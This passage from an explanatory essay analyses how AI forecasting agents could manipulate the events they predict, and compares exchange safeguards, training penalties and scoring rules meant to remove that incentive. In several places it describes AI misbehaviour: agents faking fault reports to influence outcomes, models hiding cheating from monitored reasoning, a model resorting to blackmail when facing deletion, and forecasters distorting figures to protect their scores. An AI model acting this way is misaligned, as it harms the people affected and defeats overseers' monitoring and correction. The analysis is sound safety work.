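In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose building on that by holding AI systems to objective standards of conduct, such as reasonable care, and making the people and companies behind them responsible. Since January 2026, under California's Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove that the company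 is to blame and that the system caused the harm, which is difficult to show when the ferry might have been late anyway.

### When the forecast is true

A predictor that influences events only by publishing forecasts may break no rule. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% were both self-consistent, so a newspaper that published 90% would be telling the truth, even though its forecast helped cause the run. Rule 180.1 covers false and misleading statements, and this forecast would be neither. The exaggerated ferry forecast of 63.3% was off by less than three points, and it would be hard to prove that such a small error was a lie.

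The law becomes relevant when the publisher has a hidden interest. In June 2026, a jury convicted the stock analyst Andrew Left of securities fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he used his public platform to move share prices while trading against the position he had presented. Macey and Enriques stress that the alleged wrong was deception about his holdings and intentions, and that an analyst may publish an honest negative view if he has disclosed a bet that the price will fall.

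By the same reasoning, the company in the earlier example that held 100,000 contracts on a cancellation and published 30% when its model gave 5% would be at serious risk of a fraud charge, because it lied about its forecast and hid its stake. If it had published the 5% and disclosed its contracts, it would probably be safe from that charge, though Kalshi's influence rule might still bar it from trading there if its forecasts affected the sailing.

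Harsher laws on published forecasts would also affect honest forecasters. Left called his conviction an attack on free speech and hinted at an appeal. Bloomberg Government's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* quotes a critic who fears the case will make short sellers wary of publishing negative research and then closing their positions quickly. If forecasters could face charges whenever a forecast influenced its readers, they might stop publishing the most important ones, such as a warning that a bank is weak.

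### Penalties in training

Fines and prison don't deter a model, so a developer might penalize interference during training instead. If a monitor detects an agent interfering, the training program subtracts points from that attempt's score.

The same condition applies to a predictor in training as to the deckhand. In the earlier training example, the attempt that caused the cancellation scored about 0.90 better than the three honest ones. To deter interference, the average penalty across caught and uncaught attempts must exceed 0.90. If the monitor catches one attempt in ten, the penalty must exceed 9, and if it catches one in a hundred, 90. A court couldn't usefully fine the deckhand ten million dollars, but a training penalty can be that large because it isn't limited by what the offender can pay.

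But standard GRPO removes this advantage because of its division step. When three attempts score the same and one differs, the different one gets an adjustment of the same size whether it is ahead by 0.9 or behind by 900. So if the monitor caught fewer than half of the successful interferences, training would strengthen the behaviour on average, no matter how heavy the penalty. A developer who relies on heavy penalties would have to leave out the division.

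A training penalty also works differently from a legal one. The law deters the deckhand because he might be punished next month. A model in use usually has no score left to lose, so the penalty affects it only through the habits it learned in training. A model that lost points only when the monitor caught it could learn to leave the harbour master alone, but it could instead learn to phrase its messages so that the monitor missed them.

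Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A penalty for what an agent did, such as sending a message to someone who controls the event, is harder to evade than a penalty for what it wrote about its reasons.

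### Switching a model off

Shutting a model down after it interferes resembles the lifetime ban on Santos, in that it stops further harm even if it deters no one. It is more thorough than a ban on a person because a developer can withdraw every copy of a model on the same day, while Santos could still bet elsewhere once his three-year federal ban ends. But if the developer trains the next model in the same way, the replacement may interfere too.

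The threat of shutdown is aimed mainly at the developer, which would lose the income from the model. It could influence the model only if the model cared about being kept, and it might then make the model behave worse, as it did with the model that resorted to blackmail when it faced deletion. A forecasting agent with a similar tendency would have a reason to conceal its interference.

### Building systems that follow the law

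A developer could instead train agents to obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), partly because people might otherwise use agents to do illegal work that a human employee would refuse. Such an agent would turn down the user who wanted the false fault report. The refusal itself deters nobody, but it denies the bettor the agent's help, and the bettor still risks punishment for the attempt.

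A language model can probably recite the public text of Rule 180.1 more accurately than most traders, but the rules leave out much of what matters here. An agent could obey every law and still write persuasive, truthful letters to nine central bankers or publish the more convenient of two self-consistent forecasts. Some of the law is also unsettled, so an agent asked whether the deckhand may dawdle would have little to go on besides the settlement with Santos.

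Kalshi's rule is clearer because it depends only on influence. An agent following a version of it would not trade on any event it could affect or accept a score for predicting one. Since even a small influence counts, a widely read predictor would have to give up many questions.

### Making the operator pay

Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Nobody has to show that a person intended the false report or ignored a warning, so the operator would have to pay even for the first incident. This deters whoever can change the agent's permissions.

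How well it works still depends on detection. Suppose an agent causes one needless cancellation in every 1,000 sailings, and each one costs the passengers $40,000, for an average harm of $40 a sailing. If the passengers can trace only one cancellation in ten to the agent, the operator expects to pay $4 a sailing. It will therefore leave the agent's email account open if that saves $15 a sailing. If courts multiplied the damages by ten, the operator would expect to pay $40 and would save money by closing the account. Unlike training penalties, multiplied damages are limited by the fact that a small company can go bankrupt before it pays.

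Strict liability is a poor fit for published forecasts. A weather office would have to compensate every shop that closed because of an accurate storm warning, so its safest course would be to publish nothing. Liability makes more sense when the publisher hid a stake in the outcome or knew that its forecasts were exaggerated.

### Refusing outright

These penalties are meant to deter anyone who might otherwise choose to interfere. A developer can also try to train a model that refuses to interfere whatever the reward. No law has achieved that with people. Players still take bribes despite the threat of prison, and an employer has to worry about each new worker separately. Once a model has learned to refuse, every copy of it has the same habit, even if the copy doesn't know about the penalty or fear it.

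This is probably the largest advantage that developers have over exchanges and regulators, but it depends on how reliably the model refuses. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra still broke some security and safety restrictions. If an agent could interfere on each of FutureWorld's 2,000 daily attempts and refused 99.9% of the time, it would still interfere twice a day. Because the copies share the same training, a wording that makes one of them interfere is likely to work on the others.

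To refuse interference, a model also has to recognise it. A request to fake an engine fault is easy to spot. It is harder to judge an agent's message asking the harbour office whether the old pump has been inspected lately. The agent may be doing research, but the question could prompt an inspection that keeps the ferry in port. An agent trained to refuse interference might not recognise the problem and send the message anyway, while training it to avoid all such questions would remove some of the evidence that good forecasts need.

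An agent can refuse to contact the crew and still forecast the sailing. But if publishing a forecast changes what passengers do, the predictor can avoid influencing them only by withholding the forecast from them.

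## Exclusion, limits and contract rules, and their counterparts for AI predictors

An exchange can stop the deckhand without catching him by never offering a contract on the ferry. This is a listing rule, which keeps easily rigged bets off the market, whereas a conduct rule punishes manipulation after it happens. Milder measures include banning certain traders or limiting the size of a bet. An AI developer can copy some of these measures because it decides which questions a predictor gets, what the predictor can do and how it earns its score.

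### Refusing to offer the bet

Macey and Enriques argue for listing rules, and call an event contract corruption-prone if one or more market participants can materially influence the event, either by their own conduct or through people under their influence. This definition depends only on who has influence, so nobody has to prove that a trader meant to cheat when buying the contract. The risk of manipulation grows as the contract gets narrower. One player can give away the first penalty of a match, while hardly anyone can fix a team's record over a whole season.

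Their examples include contracts on whether a website will go down, a city will lose power or a particular flight will be late, because crew, engineers and sometimes outsiders can cause these events. The ferry contract is the same kind of contract.

Their proposal is modeled on insurance law. Life insurance protects a family that would suffer if the insured person died, but a stranger who holds the same policy has a reason to want the death. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 made strangers' policies void even if no one had been harmed, while genuine insurance remained valid. A predictor scored relative to a market price resembles the stranger. In the earlier example, it gained 2.91 in log score by raising the chance of a cancellation from 5% to near certainty, and it lost nothing when the passengers were stranded.

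Macey and Enriques think that listing rules generally work better than conduct rules when a contract gives people a reason to change the event and society would lose little without the contract. In baseball, pitchers routinely throw balls instead of strikes, so nobody can identify a rigged pitch from the statistics, and a conduct rule would rarely catch one. Banning bets on single pitches removes the need to prove that a pitch was rigged and sacrifices almost no useful information. Stock markets can't use this remedy, because closing them would cut companies off from capital.

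They would be more lenient where rigging is easy to detect, as with the winner of a reality show. They would also allow contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, although only twelve people make them, because businesses need to hedge against changes in rates. They would ban the rest by default, but an exchange could overcome the ban with safeguards such as participant bans, position limits and independent verification of the result.

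Some scholars prefer conduct rules, including Turk and colleagues, whom Macey and Enriques cite. They would treat outcome manipulation as an automatic violation and enforce the ban aggressively. That would keep more markets open, but someone would still have to notice the manipulation. Deciding which contracts to exclude is also hard. Macey and Enriques would forbid a contract on a biological attack on Israel but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran, even though a government trying to bring that about would employ many people who could bet on it.

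### What American law requires of exchanges

Under US law, an exchange registered with the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but the exchange usually makes that judgement itself. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that until 2000 an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new futures contract. Now it can certify that a contract complies with the law and start trading. Exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. By June 2026, the CFTC's current leadership had not opened a public-interest review of any event contract.

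Congress gave the CFTC a separate power to review event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, and to block them if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June 2026, the CFTC proposed rules for using this power that would count most bets on sport as gaming. It said it would probably object to a contract that settles solely on one action by a particular player or team, such as the outcome of a single pitch, mainly because one person can decide the result and other traders can have little insight into it. It would also probably object to contracts on referees' calls, injuries to named athletes and fights.

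The CFTC is much less concerned about final scores and season-long statistics. Many people contribute to them over a long period, and a player who tries to distort them will usually play in a way that doesn't fit his record. The agency weighs these factors case by case, and none of them leads to an automatic ban.

The proposal covers much less than Macey and Enriques's idea. A contract involves a listed activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the payout. In the CFTC's examples, a bet on a player's touchdowns involves gaming, but a bet on attendance at the same game doesn't, because ticket buyers decide attendance. The review would therefore not normally cover a ferry's departure or a chief executive's choice of words, even though one person can decide either. Only the general duty applies to those contracts, and the exchange judges first whether it has met that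 duty. Macey and Enriques say the proposal supports their approach, but it leaves several of their worst examples largely to the exchanges.

The CFTC approved a final rule on December 4, 2026, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. Gayed reports that it keeps the test based on what determines the payout and calls for case-by-case review of contracts instead of banning whole categories. The sports examples above come from the June proposal, and the final text may treat them differently.

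### Barring insiders

Exchanges can bar candidates from betting on their own races, athletes on their own leagues and employees on their employers. A developer can similarly keep a predictor away from certain questions, tools or readers.

Sorting questions works best when nature decides the answer or the event has already happened, as with earthquakes and last March's ferry delays. The developer needs to exclude the other questions only from scoring. The predictor can still answer them, just as a crew member who may not bet on the ferry can still tell a friend whether he expects it to be late. If the predictor refused, users would ask another model. The CFTC has a similar concern about traders, and counts it against a ban if they would move to less regulated foreign markets.

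Scoring only the safe questions works if the developer sorts them accurately and if skill learned on them carries over to the rest. If a predictor could influence 2% of FutureWorld's 500 daily questions, and a filter caught nine in ten of those, one would still get through every day. The skill may not carry over either, because practice at predicting earthquakes teaches a model little about how ministers behave. And if training on safe questions has taught the model to seek high scores in general, it might keep doing so on questions that aren't scored.

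Removing tools is simpler. Without email, a trading account or a way to post online, an agent loses most of the easy ways to change events. It must not be able to get around these restrictions, and its reading must not change anything either. If the question is how many views a video will get, 2,000 training attempts a day that each load the video's page may add 2,000 views a day. Letting the agent read a stored copy of the web prevents this, but its news will be older. For most questions, removing the other tools does little harm, since FutureWorld's models improved with only a search engine.

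The developer can also choose who sees the forecast. Suppose a hotel uses the ferry forecast to decide how many clerks to keep on for late arrivals. The hotel can't delay the ferry, so if it keeps the forecast private, the forecast is useful and doesn't affect whether the ferry is late. But the harbour master, who could prevent a delay, wouldn't see it. Restricting readers therefore suits forecasts that help people adapt to an event, but defeats the purpose of forecasts that help people prevent one.

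### Limits on the size of a bet

An exchange can limit how many contracts one trader may hold. The deckhand's scheme needed about 4,170 contracts to be profitable, so a limit of 4,000 would have stopped it. Insurance law similarly does not allow a fire policy that pays twice what a house is worth, as Macey and Enriques note, because the owner would then profit from a fire.

The nearest equivalent for a predictor is a bounded score, such as the Brier score, which can't change by more than 1 on any question. But the limit deters the deckhand only because interfering has other downsides for him. A system that optimizes only its score may face none, so even a tiny gain can make interference worthwhile. Shrinking the scores wouldn't help under standard GRPO either, because its division step would make training practically the same even if a developer cut every score to a hundredth of its size.

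Using a score with a maximum, such as the Brier score, removes the log score's extra reward for causing the rarest events, but it also makes the predictor worse at judging small risks. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and the predictor gives 1%, the error worsens its score on average by 0.00008 under the Brier score and by 0.0067, about 80 times as much, under the log score. Training with the Brier score therefore does little to make the predictor distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

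A developer can give the predictor something to lose by penalizing its actions. If each message carries a penalty of 0.01, writing to 460 strangers to find one who will delay the ferry adds up to a penalty of 4.60, more than any possible gain in Brier score. But one false fault report to the harbour office carries a penalty of only 0.01 and could gain 0.88.

Limiting the weight of any one forecaster in a published average is more promising, because in Oesterheld and colleagues' model a forecaster with little weight gains little by exaggerating. Futures exchanges have to add together accounts under common control, or a trader could avoid a position limit by opening several accounts. Whoever publishes the average would have to count all forecasters that rely on the same AI model as one.

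This limit also reduces the weight of the best forecaster. Suppose one forecaster is typically 5 points off and four others are typically 15 points off, all weighted equally. If their errors are independent, the average is typically about 6 points off, only slightly worse than the best forecaster alone. If the four weaker forecasters all make the same mistake, the average is about 12 points off.

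### Longer windows and totals

Changing one pitch or one sailing can decide a narrow bet but hardly affects a season's total. The CFTC similarly sees little problem with contracts on crime rates in a general area over a long period, but thinks contracts on specific crimes could encourage people to commit them. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract also showed much less sign of manipulation than the five-minute one.

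The equivalent for a predictor is to ask it about totals and averages. Suppose the 7:00 ferry sails 90 times over a summer, with a 30% chance of being late each time. The chance that more than 35% of the sailings will be late is about 15%. Someone who makes sure that one sailing is late raises that chance by about 4 points, but raises the chance that that particular sailing is late by 70 points. A single delay matters even less if the question asks for the percentage of late sailings, with no cut-off, because it can change the answer by at most 1.1 points.

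This protection depends on each act of interference taking effort or risking detection. A deckhand would have to dawdle day after day and would soon attract attention, but an agent that can send one false fault report can easily send ninety. Aggregation also does little to stop published forecasts from influencing outcomes. If a sign at the harbour says that the ferry is usually late, passengers may take their time all summer and delay it.

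Another argument for aggregate bets is weaker when the predictors are copies of one AI model. Macey and Enriques point out that a cheat who wants to fix a whole game can't know whether other cheats are working for the opposite side. Copies scored in the same way would tend to push the outcome in the same direction.

Longer questions also slow down learning, because ninety sailings produce one result in September instead of ninety results over the summer. A forecast for the whole summer doesn't help a passenger decide when to leave home on Friday.

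### Voided bets

An exchange can cancel a bet and return the money if it discovers tampering. This deters the deckhand very little, because he gets his $3,000 back and loses only the bribe. A developer can likewise discard a predictor's score after detecting interference. If the developer detects one case in ten, nine tenths of the incentive remains. Discarding scores is therefore a weaker deterrent than a penalty, although it keeps training from reinforcing the cases that the developer catches.

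Detecting manipulation may require outside help. The CFTC favours having exchanges and sports leagues share information about suspicious trading. Similarly, a harbour office could tell an AI developer about strange fault reports so that the developer could look for them in its logs.

Developers can undo the effects of interference more easily than exchanges can. Kalshi paid out on "Earrings" before anyone had confirmed that the streams were fake, and recovering money from winners is difficult. A developer that discovers interference a month late can return to a copy of the model saved before it happened and repeat the training without the affected questions, which takes up to a month of computing.

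The developer should not let the result influence which scores it discards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the developer, suspicious of surprises, discards half the cases in which the event happens and none of the others. The event then happens in only 5.3% of the remaining cases, so training will teach the model to give it about half its true chance. The developer can avoid this bias by using only the logs to decide which scores to discard, before looking at the outcome.

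### Who decides what happened

Exchanges also need a reliable way to determine the result. In March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Polymarket referred disputed results to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, where holders with more tokens had more votes. The vote settled the contract as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until April 30. One holder reportedly cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the total. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to refund those who had lost.

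Critics accused the large holder of attacking the market. Whatever the holder's motive, the system was flawed because people who had bet on the contract could vote on whether it paid.

A developer should not use the same AI model to forecast events and to judge afterwards whether they happened, because the judge might share the forecaster's errors or favour its answers. An agent that can post online could also mislead a separate judge by publishing a false report for it to find. To prevent these problems, the developer should, before the predictor forecasts, name an official record that the predictor can't edit, and should use a judge whose reward doesn't depend on the result. The CFTC similarly looks for settlement criteria that are clear, objective and publicly verifiable.

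This safeguard transfers well to AI and places a fairly small burden on the developer, who has to give up questions without a trustworthy record and wait for those that resolve slowly. The developer also has to decide in advance whether later corrections count, as in the earlier example of an earthquake first measured at 5.9.

### A health ministry's forecaster

It is harder to make these safeguards work when a government wants forecasts so that it can change what happens. Suppose that every Monday in winter, a health ministry uses an AI forecaster to estimate the chance that hospitals will run out of beds for flu patients within three weeks. If the forecast is above 60%, the ministry postpones routine operations to free beds. One Monday, the chance of a shortage is 70% if the ministry does nothing and 20% if it postpones operations.

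If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of a shortage, the ministry acts, the chance falls to 20% and the expected Brier score is 0.41 (lower is better). If it gives 60%, the ministry waits, the chance stays at 70% and the expected score is 0.22. A forecaster that aims for the best expected score will therefore give 60%. This understates the danger by only 10 points, but makes a shortage 50 points more likely than a forecast of 70% would.

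In the table, "workable" means that a developer could use the safeguard now and expect it to stop most of what it is meant to prevent. "Partial" means that it fails to prevent much of it, and "absent" means that it offers no real protection.

| Market safeguard | Counterpart for a predictor | In general | For the health forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to list the bet | Scoring only questions it can't affect | Partial | Partial |
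| Barring insiders | Removing tools that can act | Workable | Workable against direct interference, absent against influence through the ministry |
| Barring insiders | Restricting who sees the forecast | Partial | Absent |
| Position limits | Bounded scores | Partial | Absent |
| Position limits | Limited weight for each forecaster | Partial | Partial |
| Longer windows and aggregate outcomes | Questions about totals and averages | Partial | Absent |
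| Voided bets | Discarded scores | Partial | Absent |
| Independent settlement | A record the predictor can't alter | Workable | Workable |

It would be sensible to take away the forecaster's email account, which it doesn't need. But the forecaster steers the ministry only by stating a number, and the ministry is the audience for that number, so it can't restrict who sees it. The Brier score is already bounded, and the forecaster's incentive comes from the gap between 0.41 and 0.22. A question about total admissions over the winter would be hard for any single hospital to distort, but the ministry's decisions affect every hospital, and the answer wouldn't be known until spring.

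Limiting the forecaster's weight makes it harder for its forecast alone to stop the ministry from acting. Suppose the ministry averages five independent forecasts and four of them are 70%. If the fifth forecaster says 60%, the average is still 68% and the ministry acts. To stop the ministry from acting, the fifth forecaster would have to say 20%, and its expected score would then be 0.46. But a forecaster that expects the ministry to act will also say about 20%, because that will be the true chance. If all five reason this way, the average is about 20%, the ministry does nothing and the chance of a shortage is 70%. Part of the problem is that the question doesn't specify whether the ministry will act. Asking for the chance of a shortage with and without action would fix this, but the scoring would also have to change.

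The ministry might discard the score for every week in which it acts. The forecaster could then avoid being scored in any week by forecasting above 60%. Suppose its average Brier score so far is 0.15. Whenever the chance of a shortage is between about 18% and 60%, an honest forecast has a worse expected score than that, so the forecaster would protect its average by forecasting above 60% instead. The ministry would postpone operations in many weeks when it had no need to.

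A forecast can distort the record of what happened even if nobody tampers with it. If doctors read that a bad week for flu is coming, they may test more patients, and the number of confirmed cases will rise even if no more people are ill. The ministry can avoid most of this distortion by settling the question on the number of occupied hospital beds.

The remaining option is to limit the forecaster to questions whose answers its forecasts can't affect. It could estimate how many people were in hospital with flu yesterday, which the ministry may not know for days, or forecast flu seasons in countries that never see its forecasts. Both would help the ministry's own experts, but the experts still wouldn't know whether to postpone operations next week. Under Macey and Enriques's test, a ban is best when it sacrifices little, and this one would sacrifice the most useful question of the week. That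 question is worth asking even though a few people can change the answer, as with the interest-rate contracts that Macey and Enriques would allow.

The ministry could still ask about its own hospitals but leave the answer unscored, training the forecaster only on past winters and foreign outbreaks. The forecaster would then gain nothing from saying 60% instead of 70%, unless training had left it with a habit of protecting its score. But the ministry would give up training on its most important forecasts. It would also struggle to judge them, because in the weeks when it acted on a warning, it would never learn whether the hospitals would otherwise have run out of beds.

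## Scoring and training methods that do not reward influence

To be sure it was not rewarding its forecaster for influence, the health ministry would have to leave its most useful question unscored. A betting exchange has a similar problem, because a trader's pay depends on what happens, whoever caused it. An AI developer has more options, because it can choose which events to score, whether anyone reads a forecast before the event, and how a score changes the model.

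### Training on events that are over

The simplest method is to train only on resolved questions. *AlphaBet* (2026) does this with agents that forecast the same question on several dates. Their reward is the negative Brier score, minus deductions for badly formatted answers. These deductions don't change which forecast is best, as long as no information about the outcome leaks in.

There are enough resolved questions for this. The developer needs questions about events that happened after the model's general training data end, because those data may include the outcomes of earlier events. If the data ended seven months ago and 500 new questions resolve each day, as in FutureWorld, the developer has about 105,000 questions, ten times the number in Turtel and colleagues' main run.

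Training on past events never rewards influence, but it doesn't teach a model to avoid it either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a forecaster could still come to use its influence. It might calculate the expected score of each possible forecast and pick the one that scores highest. Selecting between models and moving a model from past questions to live ones also carry risks.

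### Retraining with the world's response held fixed

A developer that publishes a model's forecasts and later retrains the model on the outcomes is also using resolved questions, but the forecasts have affected some of those outcomes. This training can still produce honest forecasts.

In the ferry example, suppose the self-consistent forecast is 60% and the slope is 0.5. If the model posts 100% for a month, the ferry is late 80% of the time. Retraining on that result ignores the forecast's effect on lateness, so the model posts 80% the next month. The ferry is then late 70% of the time, followed by 65% and 62.5% in the next two months, and the forecast approaches 60%. A forecaster that took its own effect into account would have stayed at 100%, which has the best expected Brier score.

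Oesterheld and colleagues show that several learning methods of this type reach self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Each update fits the forecast to the world's last response, without accounting for how the new forecast will change that response. The method therefore doesn't favor any self-consistent forecast over another, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. In their bank-run formula, a model that starts at 50% falls to about 12% after ten rounds, on its way to 10%. One that starts at 70% climbs towards 90%, where a run is likely and would harm depositors even though training did not reward the model for causing it.

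The method also fails where no self-consistent forecast exists. In the Covid example, a forecast of 80% triggers an intervention that cuts the chance of a surge to 25%. The retrained model forecasts 25%, the government does nothing, and the chance returns to 80%. The forecasts keep alternating between 80% and 25%, and each is wrong by 55 points.

The remedy works only if the training program ignores the forecast's effect. One way to ensure this is to publish an older copy's forecasts and score a newer copy's unpublished forecasts of the same events, so that no scored forecast has influenced anything. But if the developer keeps whichever line of models scores best, a line that makes the events it will later forecast easier to predict gains an advantage. Context swapping might help, because that benefit arrives a round later.

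### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) goes further and gives no score to a forecast that people have read. The system makes its forecast, and a random draw then determines whether anyone will see it. Usually people read the forecast and the system's reward is zero whatever happens. Occasionally a program hides the forecast, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. A system that maximises this reward will state the probability that the event would have if nobody read the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts because the state of the world in which people read the forecast has no effect on the reward.

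Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was hidden, each company earned a fixed amount from 0 to 25. When investors saw it, the company earned 70% of its fixed amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if its forecast stayed hidden, the network correctly forecasts 6, but publishing that forecast raises the company's earnings to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would come true if published, is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

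Withholding forecasts also slows learning. Suppose a model answers 500 live questions a day and needs 10,000 scored questions, about as many as Turtel and colleagues and Mantic each used.

| Share of forecasts withheld | Scored questions a day | Time to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 20 days |
| One in two | 250 | 40 days |
| One in ten | 50 | 200 days |
| One in a hundred | 5 | 5½ years |
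| One in a thousand | 0.5 | 55 years |

Halving the share of forecasts that are withheld always doubles the training time. A developer who wants to train a model from scratch within a year can't withhold much less than one in ten, and even at that rate a harbour with 20 sailings a day would need almost 14 years. Withholding fewer is still enough to check a model that has already learned from resolved questions. Detecting a 5-point bias in forecasts near 50% requires about 780 withheld forecasts, which would take five months to collect at one in a hundred.

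The method suits the health ministry's question well. If the ministry postpones operations only in response to a forecast, the chance of a shortage is 70% when it doesn't see one. The forecaster reports 70%, and the ministry postpones operations, which cuts the risk to 20%. The drawback is that the ministry must sometimes go without a forecast. In an equally risky week when the forecast is withheld, a shortage is 50 percentage points more likely than if the ministry had seen the forecast.

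The staff must also have no substitute for a hidden forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second system the same question. Suppose the ministry's staff do that, get a warning and postpone operations. The risk in the weeks when the first forecast is hidden is then 20%, so the first forecaster learns to predict 20%. In the weeks when the ministry reads that forecast, it does nothing and the risk is 70%.

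Their proof also assumes that nobody can manipulate the scoring program and that the system can affect the world only through its answer. A forecasting agent that has already written to the harbour master still benefits from the letter even if the program then hides its forecast.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the system chooses its answer inside a model of a world where nobody ever reads it. No real forecast has to be withheld, so the ministry avoids its unprotected weeks. But the model has to predict what happens when nobody reads the forecasts, and there are few data on that if people have always read them.

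### Asking about each decision separately

The ministry could instead ask for the chance of a shortage if it postpones operations and the chance if it doesn't. Boeken and colleagues prove that such conditional forecasts have a correct answer whenever the forecast affects the event only through the decision. In the Covid example, the correct forecasts would then be an 80% chance of a surge without the intervention and a 25% chance with it.

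But the ministry can check only the forecast for the decision it took. Suppose that in a very bad week the chance of a shortage is 95% if the ministry does nothing and 40% if it postpones operations. If a forecaster reports both chances honestly, the ministry postpones, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that the risk would be 96% even with postponement, it persuades the ministry to do nothing. It is then scored only on its honest 95% forecast, and its expected score is 0.05. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule removes this problem in general.

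They describe one solution, which is to score the forecaster on the result the ministry wants. Suppose the ministry rates a week 1 if there is no shortage and 0.2 if there is, and subtracts 0.2 if it postponed operations. In the very bad week, the average rating is 0.24 if the ministry does nothing and 0.48 if it postpones, so a forecaster scored on this rating gains by getting the ministry to postpone. The ministry can then add a reward for accuracy. As long as that reward is smaller than the gap of 0.24, the forecaster never gains by bringing about the worse decision to make forecasting easier. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study the related case in which an expert recommends one decision and forecasts its results.

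This gives the forecaster a stake in fewer shortages, so it is rewarded for influence that the ministry likes. An agent with access to hospital systems could also earn the reward by having patients turned away. The ministry's rating would have to cover everything the ministry cares about, which Hudson considers a serious obstacle.

### Payments that never reward harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, note that a market on whether a company will release a product on time may give an employee a reason to sabotage the release. They characterise the proper scoring rules that never give a forecaster a reason to act against the person who pays.

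A simple rule for the ferry shows how this can work. Pay each forecaster one dollar minus the squared error, and another dollar whenever the ferry leaves on time. The second dollar doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still best for someone who can't affect the sailing. A forecaster who said 90% for a late departure gets $0.99 if the ferry is late and $1.19 if it isn't. No forecast makes lateness pay better. (With the log score no fixed bonus would be enough, because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit.)

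The harbour pays that extra dollar to every forecaster. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, preventing manipulation multiplies the cost by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. That would ruin an exchange with thousands of traders, but a developer rewards its AI predictors with points, which are free.

But training can remove this protection. When standard GRPO compares four attempts at one question, all four share the same outcome. If one attempt gets the ferry cancelled with a false fault report, all four lose the bonus, so that attempt's lead over the others is the same as it would be without the bonus. To keep the protection, the developer would have to compare each attempt with something the cancellation doesn't change, such as an estimate made beforehand. The developer would also have to decide which outcome people prefer for every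 question, and a forecaster with a bonus for punctuality might press a captain to sail in a storm.

### Scoring the error and leaving out the uncertainty

Boeken and colleagues' other solution drops the part of the Brier score that rewards influence, the event's own uncertainty *p*(1 − *p*), and scores only the forecaster's error. Nobody observes *p* directly, so the developer has to estimate the error from at least two outcomes under the same forecast. If *r* is the share of *n* sailings that were late and *q* is the forecast, the score is

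(*r* − *q*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

Lower is better, and on average the score equals the true squared error. For two sailings with a posted forecast of 60%, the score is 0.16 if both are late, −0.24 if one is and 0.36 if neither is. When the true chance is 60%, the score averages zero. If the slope is 0.5 and the forecaster posts 100%, each sailing is late 80% of the time. The score is then 1 if both leave on time, which happens 4% of the time, and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.04. Exaggeration, the best strategy under the Brier score, now does worse than honesty.

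The rule also removes most of the gain from interfering by other means. An agent that makes a cancellation 99% likely and reports 99% has an average score of zero, and so does one that leaves the ferry alone and correctly reports 5%. A forecaster that isn't sure of the true chance still has some incentive to interfere. If it thinks 5% and 25% are equally likely, its best report is 15%, with an expected error of 0.01 that it could remove by forcing the event. Under the Brier score, forcing the event would gain it about 0.12, twelve times as much.

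The sailings must be independent and have the same chance of being late, so one storm that delays both would spoil the estimate. The method can't score a forecast of a presidential election. It also gives the 10% and 90% forecasts of a bank run the same score, since neither contains an error.

Chan subtracts the audit penalty from a fixed amount instead of from a Brier score, so the forecaster's reward no longer depends on the outcome. Honesty is then exactly optimal. The auditor still needs to know the true probability. A harbour could estimate it from sailings whose forecasts it withheld, but a one-off event offers no such comparison.

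A developer can also grade something other than accuracy. The AI grader that Chai and colleagues used never received the outcomes, so changing an event could not have improved the grade. Their 35-billion-parameter model came second on both measures of FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. The model could still learn to raise its grades without reasoning any better.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. If a model gives the ferry a 40% chance of being late and a 65% chance of being on time, someone can sell it both contracts for $1.05 and pay out only $1. Andrews and Sarkar's program finds the largest guaranteed profit available from a model's forecasts about stock returns. The models were often inconsistent, and irrelevant details in a question could make the inconsistency ten times worse. Training on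 this test would not reward influence. It would also do little for accuracy, because a model can pass by saying 90% late and 10% on time about a ferry that is never late.

### A rule that keeps yes-or-no forecasts honest

Under the Brier score, the best report differs from the true probability by the slope times the report's distance from 50%. Other scoring rules replace the distance from 50% with a different factor. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, on yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the slope has a known limit.

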